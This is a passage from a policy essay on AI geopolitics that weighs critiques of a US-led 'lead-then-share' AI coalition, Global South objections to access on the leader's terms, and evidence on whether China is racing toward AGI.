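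Leaving Amodei's coalition would be harder than joining it. Members with full authority over their own affairs could presumably leave, but the less attractive the coalition makes life outside, the more they would lose by going. A country whose hospitals and tax office ran on rented American models could not change supplier quickly. Any club that reserves benefits for its members makes leaving harder, including the European Union, but the EU's treaties set out a procedure for leaving, which Britain used, while Amodei describes no such procedure.

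American companies would sell much of what the coalition shared, and they have already used the story of a race with China to win contracts and fight regulation. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), opponents also used this story to resist a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms. The institute says the story is now also used to justify subsidies, public investment and export controls, and helps companies become too strategically important to fail. It thinks warnings about existential danger also help the companies by making their products seem all-powerful.

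The institute treated AGI as largely a marketing myth, a view that AI's progress since then has made much harder to believe. Its argument about who benefits still holds, because a technology that works is worth even more to its owners.

In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Lisa Su, who runs the American chipmaker AMD, disagrees with Amodei about sales to China. She accepts controls on the most advanced chips but sees an opportunity in spreading American technology around the world. The Trump administration planned to let AMD and Nvidia sell certain chips to China and to take 15 per cent of the revenue. These differences make it difficult to portray American AI policy as the work of a single corporate interest. Carr would have noticed, though, that each executive's idea of the national interest suits their own company, since Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories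 that are short of chips and AMD sells chips.

Nvidia can even profit from countries that want to escape American dominance. It coined the term "sovereign AI", according to the AI Now Institute, and it sells the chips that such projects run on. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the administration's export drive as the next stage of an imperial ambition. It argues that American technology companies looked abroad because they had reached the limits of what they could earn behind export controls.

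### Civilisations and the "Yellow Peril"

Carr and Gramsci explain how a leader makes its own side look like the side of humanity. Some critics add that American talk of an AI race makes China look opposed to humanity. McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, followed American coverage of the race in 2022 and 2023 and found that it drew on older ideas, including Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilisations", the theory that cultures, more than states or ideologies, would be the source of conflict after the Cold War. For example, an American air force general suggested in 2023 that the American approach to military AI was more ethical than its rivals' because American society was Judeo-Christian.

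The other idea is the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear that people from Asia would overrun or control the West. In the 1980s this fear extended to Japanese technology. In Detroit in 1982, two men who blamed Japanese competition for job losses in the car industry beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death. McInerney sees the same confusion of people with governments in the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018. Eighty-eight per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

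The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 brought more of this language. Povolny's *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (2025) quotes the chief technology officer of Palantir, a defence contractor, telling Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". The Cairo Review describes a related shift in policy, in which American officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general, and then increasingly about misuse by China.

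McInerney closely reads telling examples instead of counting how often such language occurs, so the article shows that influential people use it, but not how common it is. It also does not answer the argument that China's system of government makes Chinese dominance dangerous. McInerney accepts that criticism of the Chinese state's violence in Xinjiang is legitimate, but objects to explaining that violence by culture. Amodei's programme mostly avoids this kind of cultural explanation. It would in principle admit a China that met its conditions, which would make no sense if the conflict were between civilisations. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers depends on who owns a company, not on anyone's ancestry.

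But a politician promoting the strategy to voters may not be so careful. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* reports that allies of the American technology industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on AI's existential threat with two Chinese scholars. If talking to Chinese scientists about safety looks disloyal, the safety cooperation Anthropic says it wants will be harder to arrange, however large the American lead is.

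### An interested accuser

Chinese leaders complained of American "hegemonism" long before the AI race. Kristol and Kagan mention one such complaint, by Boris Yeltsin and Jiang Zemin in 1996, and recommend taking it as a compliment. The state-run Global Times now makes the same charge about AI. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who say that Amodei's call for slower development and Republican leaders' rejection of a moratorium both aim to preserve American technological hegemony. The charge fits these opposite policies equally well, so it does not explain either one.

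The Chinese government also has its own reasons for making this charge. Chinese companies compete with American ones for the customers a coalition would recruit, and the foreign ministry proposes the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all" as an alternative. Carr's analysis applies as readily to that phrase as to Amodei's writing. China's interest does not make the charge false, and realists and critical theorists in the West reached similar conclusions without sharing that interest.

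### Ikenberry's answer

Ikenberry would accept the word "hegemony". His *A World of Our Making*, published in Democracy Journal, calls the system that the United States built after the Second World War a "liberal hegemonic order" and says that it rested on bargains about power and authority. He answers the critics by arguing that such a bargain can be real. The weaker states got protection, open markets and a voice, and the stronger one got followers it did not have to coerce. The best evidence for his view is that America's allies stayed after 1991, when they no longer needed protection from the Soviet Union and realists could give them good reasons to drift away. Several former Soviet satellites also asked to join them.

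Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, admired Ikenberry's history but doubted that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization really limit a hegemon. That doubt looked reasonable in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq without the approval of the United Nations Security Council and against the wishes of France and Germany. Ikenberry himself seriously considered whether the American order was turning into an old-style empire.

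Ikenberry's theory gives defenders of a lead-then-share strategy a standard to aim for. The coalition could put its membership rules and chip licences under a body in which the United States sometimes loses the vote. America's partners also have bargaining power, because the coalition's control over chips depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. It is still unclear whether outsiders could check that the leader was keeping its word.

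In Ikenberry's theory, a leading state restrains itself because it expects its advantage to fade and because ruling unwilling followers takes a lot of resources. A decisive advantage in AI might remove both reasons, since the lead might never fade and machines could do the enforcing. The theory therefore suggests that a coalition that meant to bind itself would have to do so before it won, while other countries could still refuse to cooperate. Amodei, however, wants the coalition to gain a clear advantage before it strikes the bargain.

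## The Global South objection: sharing on the leader's terms

If Amodei's strategy went as planned, most of the world would negotiate with the coalition after it had won. Many critics in Africa, Asia and Latin America would object even if they trusted the coalition, because it would still decide what to supply and when to stop. They make four complaints, which need different remedies.

| Complaint | What would answer it |
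|---|---|
| Other countries have no say over the terms | Votes on the rules, or a treaty they help to write |
| The supplier can withdraw access | Narrow, agreed grounds for withdrawal, or a copy of the model to keep |
| Services run on foreign chips and clouds | Computing centres and skilled staff under the country's own control |
| Foreign companies take data, minerals and labour and own the result | Payment, shares in the companies, or control over how they use the data |

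A government might gain a vote on safety rules and still rent every model it uses. It might also receive large payments but have no vote and no data centre.

### No say over the terms

Countries that build no frontier models still have to regulate them. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) points out that the most important safety tests happen elsewhere, and that "best practice" rules assume stronger institutions than many developing countries have. A country with poorly protected banks and hospitals may also be among the first to suffer when a dangerous capability spreads.

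*Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), from the South Centre, a research organisation run by developing countries, argues that poorer countries' priorities get lost partly because there are so many forums. The G7, the G20, the BRICS group of emerging economies and a series of summits produce overlapping and sometimes contradictory rules. The South Centre wants the United Nations to coordinate these efforts. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, and the panel chose Maria Ressa of the Philippines as one of its two chairs. But the panel's job is to assess evidence, so it can't set terms for anyone's chips or models.

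The Brazilian policy specialist James Görgen wants binding agreements between governments. In *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India*, he argues that when governments share decisions with companies, influence goes to whoever has the most money. His example is ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, which he thinks American technology companies came to control after Washington gave up its oversight. He also argues that the World Summit on the Information Society, which began in 2003, produced decades of rhetoric without redistributing any power. The United Nations sponsored that process, so this example is also a reason not to expect much from the UN.

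### Access that someone else can withdraw

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, judged it too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations. India was not on the list of countries with access (ThePrint's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos*, 2026). Indian payment companies, including Razorpay and Pine Labs, asked to test the model on their own systems before attackers had anything similar (Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos*, 2026). India's finance minister called an emergency meeting with the central bank. According to ORF Middle East, part of an Indian think tank, a Singaporean minister told parliament not to assume "that we will always have early access to every frontier model".

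By early June Anthropic was extending access to selected organisations in 15 countries, this time including India (Entrepreneur India's *Mythos is Coming to India*, 2026). The US Commerce Department then issued an export order that required checks on foreign users, and Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, was unavailable outside the United States from mid-June until 1 July, according to the technology investor Tomasz Tunguz.

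The two episodes support the complaint to different degrees. Anthropic had a safety reason for its caution in April, and it widened access within two months. In June a foreign government cut off customers who already had the product. *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, stresses that these customers had no recourse. *No longer a fable, not a myth either* (2026), a commentary in the Nigerian outlet News Times, concludes that states that claim strategic autonomy can no longer treat AI as a service to buy abroad. *Open platforms beat power plays*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many governments and businesses are speeding up efforts to get AI that nobody else can shut off.

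European sanctions have had a similar effect on an Indian company. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, one of India's largest private refiners, because the European Union had sanctioned it over its Russian ties. *Who Holds the Kill Switch?*, an article in the Indian magazine *Open*, objects that no Indian court had ordered this. Microsoft later restored the services. The law professor Theodore Christakis, in an analysis summarised by the Cross-Border Data Forum, treats the case as a test of what a digital "kill switch" looks like when a democratic bloc uses it. Many people would approve of the aim of putting pressure on Russia, but the case showed Indian officials that friendly democracies might cut off a service for reasons unrelated to how India uses it.

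### Foreign chips and clouds

Africa and Latin America together have only 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Zakir Kibria, a policy analyst in Kathmandu. In *Why the Global South should rewrite AI's colonial code*, Kibria argues that the United States praises open models while restricting chips, China promises "inclusive infrastructure", and neither superpower gives up control.

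Putting the data centre inside the country does not necessarily help. Görgen notes that a foreign company can still control a cloud service hosted in Brazil. American cloud companies now sell "sovereign" versions of their services in Europe. Sukumar (2025), in *Tech’s ‘Sovereignty Washing’ in Europe Will Ripple in the Global South*, warns that these promises of sovereignty deserve scepticism and could do harm in developing countries.

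A government can also download an open model, which nobody can later switch off. Kibria is suspicious of this too, because Meta withholds the training data for its Llama models and restricts their commercial use. He would rather see neighbouring countries pool their money. Angola and Nigeria, for example, could build solar-powered data centres for African health records. Such centres would make it much harder for others to withdraw access, but they would still need imported chips, as data centres in almost every country do.

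Karen Hao, an American journalist who writes about the AI industry, thinks countries should stop trying to join Silicon Valley's contest. In *Data Rich* (2026), she recommends small, specialised models that communities design for themselves, and cites Masakhane, an African network that works on the continent's languages. Her main example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, which built a speech recognition tool to transcribe its archive and refused to give the recordings to large technology companies. Small models work well for transcription or for managing an electricity grid. But the Indian payment companies wanted Mythos because they were worried about what a frontier model could do to their systems, and they would not have learned that from a small local model.

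### The colonial comparison

Critics draw the comparison with colonialism most directly when they complain about data, minerals and labour. Colonies exported raw materials cheaply and bought back finished goods. Kibria sees the same pattern when Kenyans label images for American companies and Venezuelans remove toxic content from chatbots. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, President Macron of France warned countries against becoming data mines for foreign companies (Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*). Hao quotes the two leaders of Te Hiku Media, who call data "the last frontier of colonization".

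*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, gives a more careful, academic version of the objection. It distinguishes colonialism, meaning rule over territory, from "coloniality", the unequal relationships that outlast it. The paper describes companies testing systems on people with weak legal protection, as when Cambridge Analytica worked on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before using its methods in Britain and the United States. It also criticises charitable AI projects in which outsiders decide what a poor country needs. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, so some of this criticism came from inside a leading laboratory.

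Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias make a broader claim in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), defining data colonialism as the appropriation of human life itself, which companies turn into data and then into profit. Companies treat data as though it were there for anyone to collect, much as colonisers called land empty and took it. Couldry and Mejias compare terms of service to the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read to indigenous people, in a language they did not understand, before seizing their land.

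Hao adds that empires justify themselves, and that technology companies do so by presenting themselves as the "good empire", which must control AI because a "bad actor" would otherwise use it to destroy humanity. The main defence of lead-then-share strategies has the same structure. This is a reason to be suspicious of the defence, but it does not show that the defence is wrong.

The comparison fits the pattern of trade well. It also fits charitable projects and safety rules that people design for others without asking them. It strains in other places:

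- **Force.** Colonial powers conquered territory and killed people who resisted. Kibria likens data work to the *encomienda*, under which Spain granted settlers the forced labour of indigenous people, but a badly paid worker in Nairobi can quit.
- **Loss.** A mine is empty after foreigners have emptied it, whereas an archive is still there after a company copies it. What its owners lose is control and income.
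- **Location.** Companies collect data from Americans and Europeans too. Couldry and Mejias accept this, which makes their theory more general but less specific to the Global South.
- **Neglect.** Many complaints are about too little extraction. The National's *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026), from a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, notes that translation tools fail on languages with hundreds of millions of speakers because the training data contains so little of them.

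### Why a leader would share

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sort the motives for benefit-sharing into three groups. Some people want economic growth in poorer countries and help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Others want technological self-determination, so that a country can develop and regulate AI according to its own values. The rest have geopolitical reasons, of which the report gives four:

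1. Access to benefits can reward countries for adopting safety standards.
2. A believable promise to share makes losing a race less costly, so fewer states need to run it.
3. Sharing defensive tools, such as AI that detects cyberattacks or epidemics, protects the giver as well.
4. Gifts win partners, who may then support the giver's foreign policy, enforce its export controls or buy its products.

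O'Keefe's plan rests mainly on the first of these, and Amodei's relies heavily on the fourth. Dennis and colleagues openly acknowledge that the motives are in tension, since pressure on a weaker state looks like a harm to someone who cares about self-determination but may look like a benefit to someone who cares about geopolitics. They warn that a leader could break its promise after a recipient had come to depend on it, leaving that country more vulnerable than before. They also say that some conditions would prevent independence, such as a ban on developing competing models or a requirement to use only the giver's cloud.

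What the leader shares matters as well. Computing power and training help a country build its own systems but may also spread dangerous abilities. Access to a finished model is easier to arrange. Money gives recipients the most freedom, but *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* cautions that it may give them no part in developing the technology.

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect the geopolitical motives to prevail. They compare sharing AI to foreign aid used as a tool of rivalry, and think it may affect the world order more because fewer middle powers can offer an alternative. They understand why advocates present sharing to Washington as a way to reinforce American hegemony, because this may bring about some sharing soon. But they fear it will further concentrate power in the United States and China, and they think earlier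 agreements on genetic resources and outer space failed to correct such imbalances. They would instead look to countries with bargaining power, starting with India, OpenAI's second-largest market.

Wiaterek and Snoeij later joined a larger group that tried to design a fairer scheme. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, December 2025) combines redistribution of AI's economic gains, technology transfer with training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The group therefore accepts that a fair scheme would still withhold some capabilities, so its disagreement with Amodei is about who decides which ones.

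### What governments have asked for and been offered

Before the New Delhi summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) suggested that India might ask signatories to commit to open-weight models and representative datasets. It also suggested that holders of AI patents could pool them, as some drug companies have done for life-saving medicines. At the summit, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries.

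The AI Impact Summit (2026) ended with the New Delhi Declaration, whose published list of endorsers includes 87 states, among them the United States, China and Russia. The endorsers recognised that access to AI resources matters for every country, but they only "take note" of a voluntary, non-binding charter on spreading those resources and of several other voluntary platforms. The declaration includes no fund or patent pool, and favours open-source applications only "where appropriate".

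Observers from the Global South disagree about the summit text. The South Centre thinks it identifies developing countries' priorities and gives the United Nations something to build on. The National calls it a decisive step and celebrates the deals that Emirati companies made around the summit. Görgen considers it a squandered opportunity. He points out that the text never mentions developing countries or technology transfer, and reports that Brazil's President Lula hesitated to sign because it left out the United Nations. Görgen is right that the commitments oblige nobody to share anything, since they are voluntary, but a binding text would probably have had far fewer signatures.

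Görgen was more troubled that India joined Pax Silica on 20 February. Pax Silica is an American-led group for securing the supply chain from minerals to AI, and the State Department offers its members a "concierge service" to help them buy advanced chips. Combs (2026) reports in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* that Washington expanded the initiative in June. Brazil stayed out, so it did not have to align its export policy with Washington's, but it also did not get help buying chips.

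China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI body in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement that established the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members by August, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. A council of members will make the decisions, and any state may join. China ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), and its foreign ministry then counted 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, Xinhua, 2026, in Chinese).

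WAICO promises training, joint research and help matching countries that need AI with suppliers. Asia Times reports that China has pledged 5,000 training and research places over five years. If only the other 37 members shared them, each would get about 27 a year, which is useful but will not build an AI industry. In Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's technology ministry presents membership as a sign of its commitment to AI and international cooperation. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in India's World, thinks Beijing hopes to win support for a state-centred vision of technology. SESEC, which monitors Chinese standards for European organisations, leaves open whether members will shape the rules or adopt China's. India has not joined, though many of its BRICS partners have, according to The Week's *The geopolitics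 of AI* (2026).

The American offer is the Trump administration's commercial export drive. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups of companies, and American diplomats will present their packages to foreign governments as a "menu" (Stan, 2026, in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Chosen packages get faster export reviews and referrals for federal financing. Selection does not come with a contract, and only 19 companies lead the 33 groups (IANS, 2026, in *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*). The US Department of Commerce says the programme should help build the world's AI infrastructure on American "technology, standards, and values". The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies (Simpson Thacher, 2026, in the law firm memo *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program*).

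This programme promises buyers quick delivery of much better technology than a training course offers, but it gives them no vote. It may also add little to what the market would supply, since Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn Washington against merely approving deals that companies would pursue anyway.

### Conditions and bargaining power

Defenders of conditional sharing reply that exclusion is worse. A clinic with no doctor gains from a rented AI model even if the owner may later withdraw it, and a government that refused every revocable service would also have to do without foreign cloud computing and most modern software. India's behaviour supports this reply. Its companies asked for access when they were left out, and its government joined the American supply-chain group.

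Some conditions also protect everyone. If a model can help design a biological weapon, the supplier needs to know who is using it and be able to cut them off. Kenya has as much reason as the United States to want this. But the supplier can use the same power to cut off a country because it dislikes how that country votes at the United Nations.

A useful test is therefore whether a condition reduces a danger that comes from the shared technology itself. Security for model weights and a ban on weapons research do this, but a duty to support the giver's foreign policy or buy only from its companies does not. Amodei's terms include both kinds of condition, since he wants members to adopt safeguards and to support the coalition's strategy. Recipients would have less to fear if access could be withdrawn only on narrow grounds and an outside body could hear appeals, but foreign users of Fable had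 neither protection in June 2026.

Rivalry between suppliers may help buyers more than any rule. The government in the discussion of hegemony valued membership in the coalition at 10 and, once under pressure, would concede up to 9 for it. If China now offers it a package worth 5, the coalition can demand at most 5, so the government gains from the Chinese offer even if it never accepts it.

How much a country gains depends on what it has to offer. India has a huge market and many engineers, while Lesotho, which joined WAICO, has little that either superpower needs. Kibria suggests that small countries could bargain together, as do Wiaterek and Snoeij, but India and Brazil have already made different choices. Suppliers can also make switching expensive by selling chips, cloud and models as one package. The Commerce Department loosened this bundling slightly on 30 November, when it created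 a way for companies to offer only the parts a particular deal requires.

Other countries would lose this bargaining power if Amodei's strategy succeeded. Once the coalition's rivals had accepted its terms, these countries would no longer have a competing offer to take to Washington.

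## Would China race whatever the United States did?

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) begins with an argument that Thompson, a journalist, often hears from people who worry about AI safety. They say America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Defenders of a democratic lead rely on that last claim being true, while the arms-control critics need it to be at least partly false.

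People often treat three claims as one: that China competes in AI, that its government is trying to build superintelligence, and that it would do so whatever the United States did. There is plenty of evidence that China competes, much less about its government's aim, and almost none that bears directly on what China would do if the United States held back.

### Competition that began before the chip controls

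In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan. According to the summary in MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive*, the plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. It also called for the output of the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion, in 2030. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

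As early as October 2018, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a way to win the initiative in global technological competition. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* quotes that speech and a similar one from April 2025.

China's armed forces have their own reasons to want AI. According to Anthropic, Chinese military strategists hope that "intelligentization", meaning building AI into their forces, will let them catch up with the American military and eventually overtake it. It also says the army already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic gains if Washington sees Chinese AI as a threat, but its claim is unsurprising, because China was trying to catch up with American forces long before chatbots existed.

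Chinese companies and the Chinese military would probably keep developing AI even if every American AI laboratory closed tomorrow, because the companies would still want customers and the generals would still want better drones. Neither goal requires superintelligence, so their plans are weak evidence of whether Beijing is trying to build it.

### The case that Beijing is not aiming at superintelligence

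The best-known argument that China is not racing is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and saw today's methods as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. They concluded that the race to AGI was between American companies.

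Their best evidence is what the Chinese government did after Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that performed about as well as Western ones. Beijing increased its commitment to its AI+ initiative, which promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, science, public services and government. A government bent on superintelligence might have chosen one company and given it every chip it could find. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, and that AI is now "far and away the technology they care the most about". He said Americans read every new result as a sign of how close AGI is, whereas China's leaders have not settled on that conclusion in advance.

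China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, fits this account. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan. Yet it covers general-purpose AI in only part of a sentence, which encourages researchers to explore "development pathways" towards it. Johanna Costigan, another contributor, noted that the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention general-purpose AI. She inferred that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but not urgent.

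Even that part of a sentence is hard to interpret, because the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI in the American sense or simply AI that is useful for many purposes. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another replied that a five-year plan matters more than those documents because the state usually ties provincial leaders' promotions to it. If so, even a passing mention in the plan could affect where money is spent.

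China's restraint may also be partly a matter of necessity. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's emphasis on efficiency, adoption and robots partly to government policy and partly to the fact that Chinese companies cannot buy enough advanced chips to compete on size. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, similarly suspects that each country imagines the kind of AGI it is best equipped to build. Chinese researchers, with plenty of factories and few chips, expect it to emerge slowly through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans, with plenty of chips, expect software to improve itself very quickly.

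If they are right, some of the best evidence that China is not racing comes from a period when American policy was holding it back, so critics of export controls cannot assume that China would stay as relaxed about AGI if it had all the chips it wanted.

### The case that it is

The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, thinks the emphasis on adoption has misled outsiders. It says the Chinese government pursues adoption and frontier research together, because adoption brings growth and public support, while breakthroughs give China technology that foreigners cannot take away. The 2017 plan included research on the theory of general AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute devoted to general AI, and in 2023 the city published measures to promote it, including shared computing power and open training data. Anhui, Inner Mongolia and Shanghai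 followed with their own competitions and programmes.

Jamestown shows convincingly that Chinese officials have funded research into general AI since before the chip controls. Its claim that AGI is a top-priority project is weaker. Its main evidence, the AI+ document of August 2025, is about AI agents, industry and public administration. Jamestown counts these as "AGI-linked" or "AGI-adjacent", but most AI policies anywhere would meet that standard. It also doesn't distinguish AGI from superintelligence. In the evidence it presents, only a company executive, Alibaba's Eddie Wu, names superintelligence as a goal.

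Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar view from scientific papers. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* finds that many credible Chinese scholars take the quest for AGI seriously and work under a mandate to gain a "first mover advantage". CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* goes further and takes the rise of DeepSeek as confirmation that the two countries are racing to AGI. DeepSeek's success shows that a Chinese company could compete at the frontier, but it is poor evidence of what the government wants.

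### What the laboratories want

The laboratories are much more open about their ambitions. In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, spoke privately to investors for nearly four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. Feng (2026) notes in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek did not confirm the transcript. But an investor in the company told Li and Wen (2026), of China's *National Business Daily*, that it was genuine.

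Liang said that DeepSeek works only on the main path to AGI and that its products are by-products. He described that path as a staircase, and an American laboratory might have described the same steps, except for the last. In his account, models learned to reason step by step in 2025 and to act as agents in 2026. Next they must learn continuously, instead of only during training. Then comes what he called a singularity, when a model can research and build its own successor. The last step is robots that do housework and look after the elderly.

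Liang blamed the gap with the United States on computing power. By his estimate, the largest American models use about 800 billion of their weights at a time, and the largest Chinese ones use tens of billions. Training a model of the American size would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. According to Phoenix Technology's summary of the transcript (2026), DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 of Nvidia's older H-series chips, and Liang put the gap at 12 to 18 months. If he was right, the United States already had a lead as large as the one Anthropic hoped to secure by 2028.

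Liang was raising money, so he had reason to sound ambitious and to blame his problems on something money could fix. But he also told the investors that DeepSeek was a long way from putting business first, and he had little reason to make that up for them.

Lin (2026), of Hangzhou's *City Express*, reports that DeepSeek then raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7 billion, in June. Liang put in about 20 billion, and the investors included a national AI industry fund. The Chinese state therefore has a stake in a laboratory whose founder wants AI that improves itself. But the funding falls well short of a Manhattan Project. Liang had said that even 50 billion yuan would not pay to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026.

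Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier on this. He also said the companies see themselves as fast followers that can let American laboratories solve the hard problems of alignment and security and then build on the results.

Evidence from the autumn of 2026 shows a wider gap between the companies and the state. Thompson reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which would manage its own improvement without people. Officials have stayed vague. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the American summary of the talks used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), said that China respected the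 choice of term and that AI's advancement was an ongoing process. Such a guarded reply could have come from a government racing for superintelligence or from one that did not want to argue about a word.

China could also start racing later. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the writer Dan Wang is quoted arguing that Chinese laboratories are close enough to follow soon after any American breakthrough, just as the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself. If the United States slowed down because Beijing seemed uninterested in racing, it would be relying on Beijing to remain uninterested.

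### What "whatever the United States did" means

A simple equation helps to separate the claims about American influence. Let U be the American effort in AI and C the Chinese effort, and suppose that:

C = a + bU

Here a is the effort China would make if the United States made none, and b measures how strongly China responds to American effort. If China would race just as hard whatever the United States did, b is 0. The arms-control critics think b is positive, so that more American effort leads to more Chinese effort. Someone who, like Aschenbrenner, expects Beijing to exploit American hesitation thinks b is negative.

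Suppose China's effort equals 40 plus 0.2 times American effort. If American effort is 100, China's is 60. If the United States halves its effort, China's falls to 50. China would still be racing, as the defenders say, but American effort would also have been making the race faster, as the critics say. Much of the public argument assumes that only one of these can be true.

Imitation, as well as fear, could make b positive. A fast follower slows down when the leader does, because it has fewer discoveries to build on and fewer models to copy. American restraint could therefore slow China even if it reassured no one in Beijing. This would help in a short pause, but the effect would shrink as the Chinese laboratories caught up.

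Chip controls can make China both more eager to compete and less able to, and people who talk about "the effect of the controls" often mean only one of these.

### Before and after October 2022

The Biden administration introduced the first sweeping chip controls against China in October 2022. Chinese policy changed afterwards, as one would expect if American policy had provoked the race.

Spending is the hardest part to compare. Meta-Guide's *China's accelerated rise in AI power and global competition*, a secondary source, gives CSET's estimate for 2018 and Bank of America's projection for 2025. The rest of the comparison draws on the two most recent five-year plans and the history of China's national chip fund.

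| | Before October 2022 | After October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Government money for AI | A few billion dollars for research and development in 2018 | Up to 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion) of capital investment in 2025 |
| Mentions of AI in the five-year plan | 6 (2021) | 52 (2026) |
| Size of the national chip fund's rounds | 139 billion yuan (2014), 204 billion yuan (2019) | 344 billion yuan (2024) |
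| Self-reliance in chips | A goal of Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015 | The 2026 plan calls for "decisive breakthroughs" in key technologies |

The jump in spending is the least reliable figure in the table. The estimate for 2018 covers research, while the projection for 2025 covers things such as data centres and their chips. Investment of that kind rose almost everywhere once companies learned that larger models worked better, so much of the Chinese increase would probably have happened under any American policy.

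A deeper problem is that counting the mentions of AI in each plan cannot show whether the chip controls or the boom in generative AI changed Beijing's mind. The policy analyst Paul Triolo notes in DigiChina's forum that China drafted its previous plan before both. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the controls. Although ChatGPT came from an American company, it would have excited Chinese officials and investors even if Washington had never restricted chips.

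American pressure began before October 2022. Washington cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers in April 2018, six months before Xi's first Politburo speech on AI, and restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019, five months before the second round of the chip fund. Only the 2014 fund and Made in China 2025 clearly came before these measures. They show that the United States did not create China's wish to make its own chips, but not how hard China would have pursued it without American pressure. The fund's second round was 47 per cent larger than its first, and its third was 69 per cent larger than its second. That growth might reflect the controls or the rising cost of chip factories.

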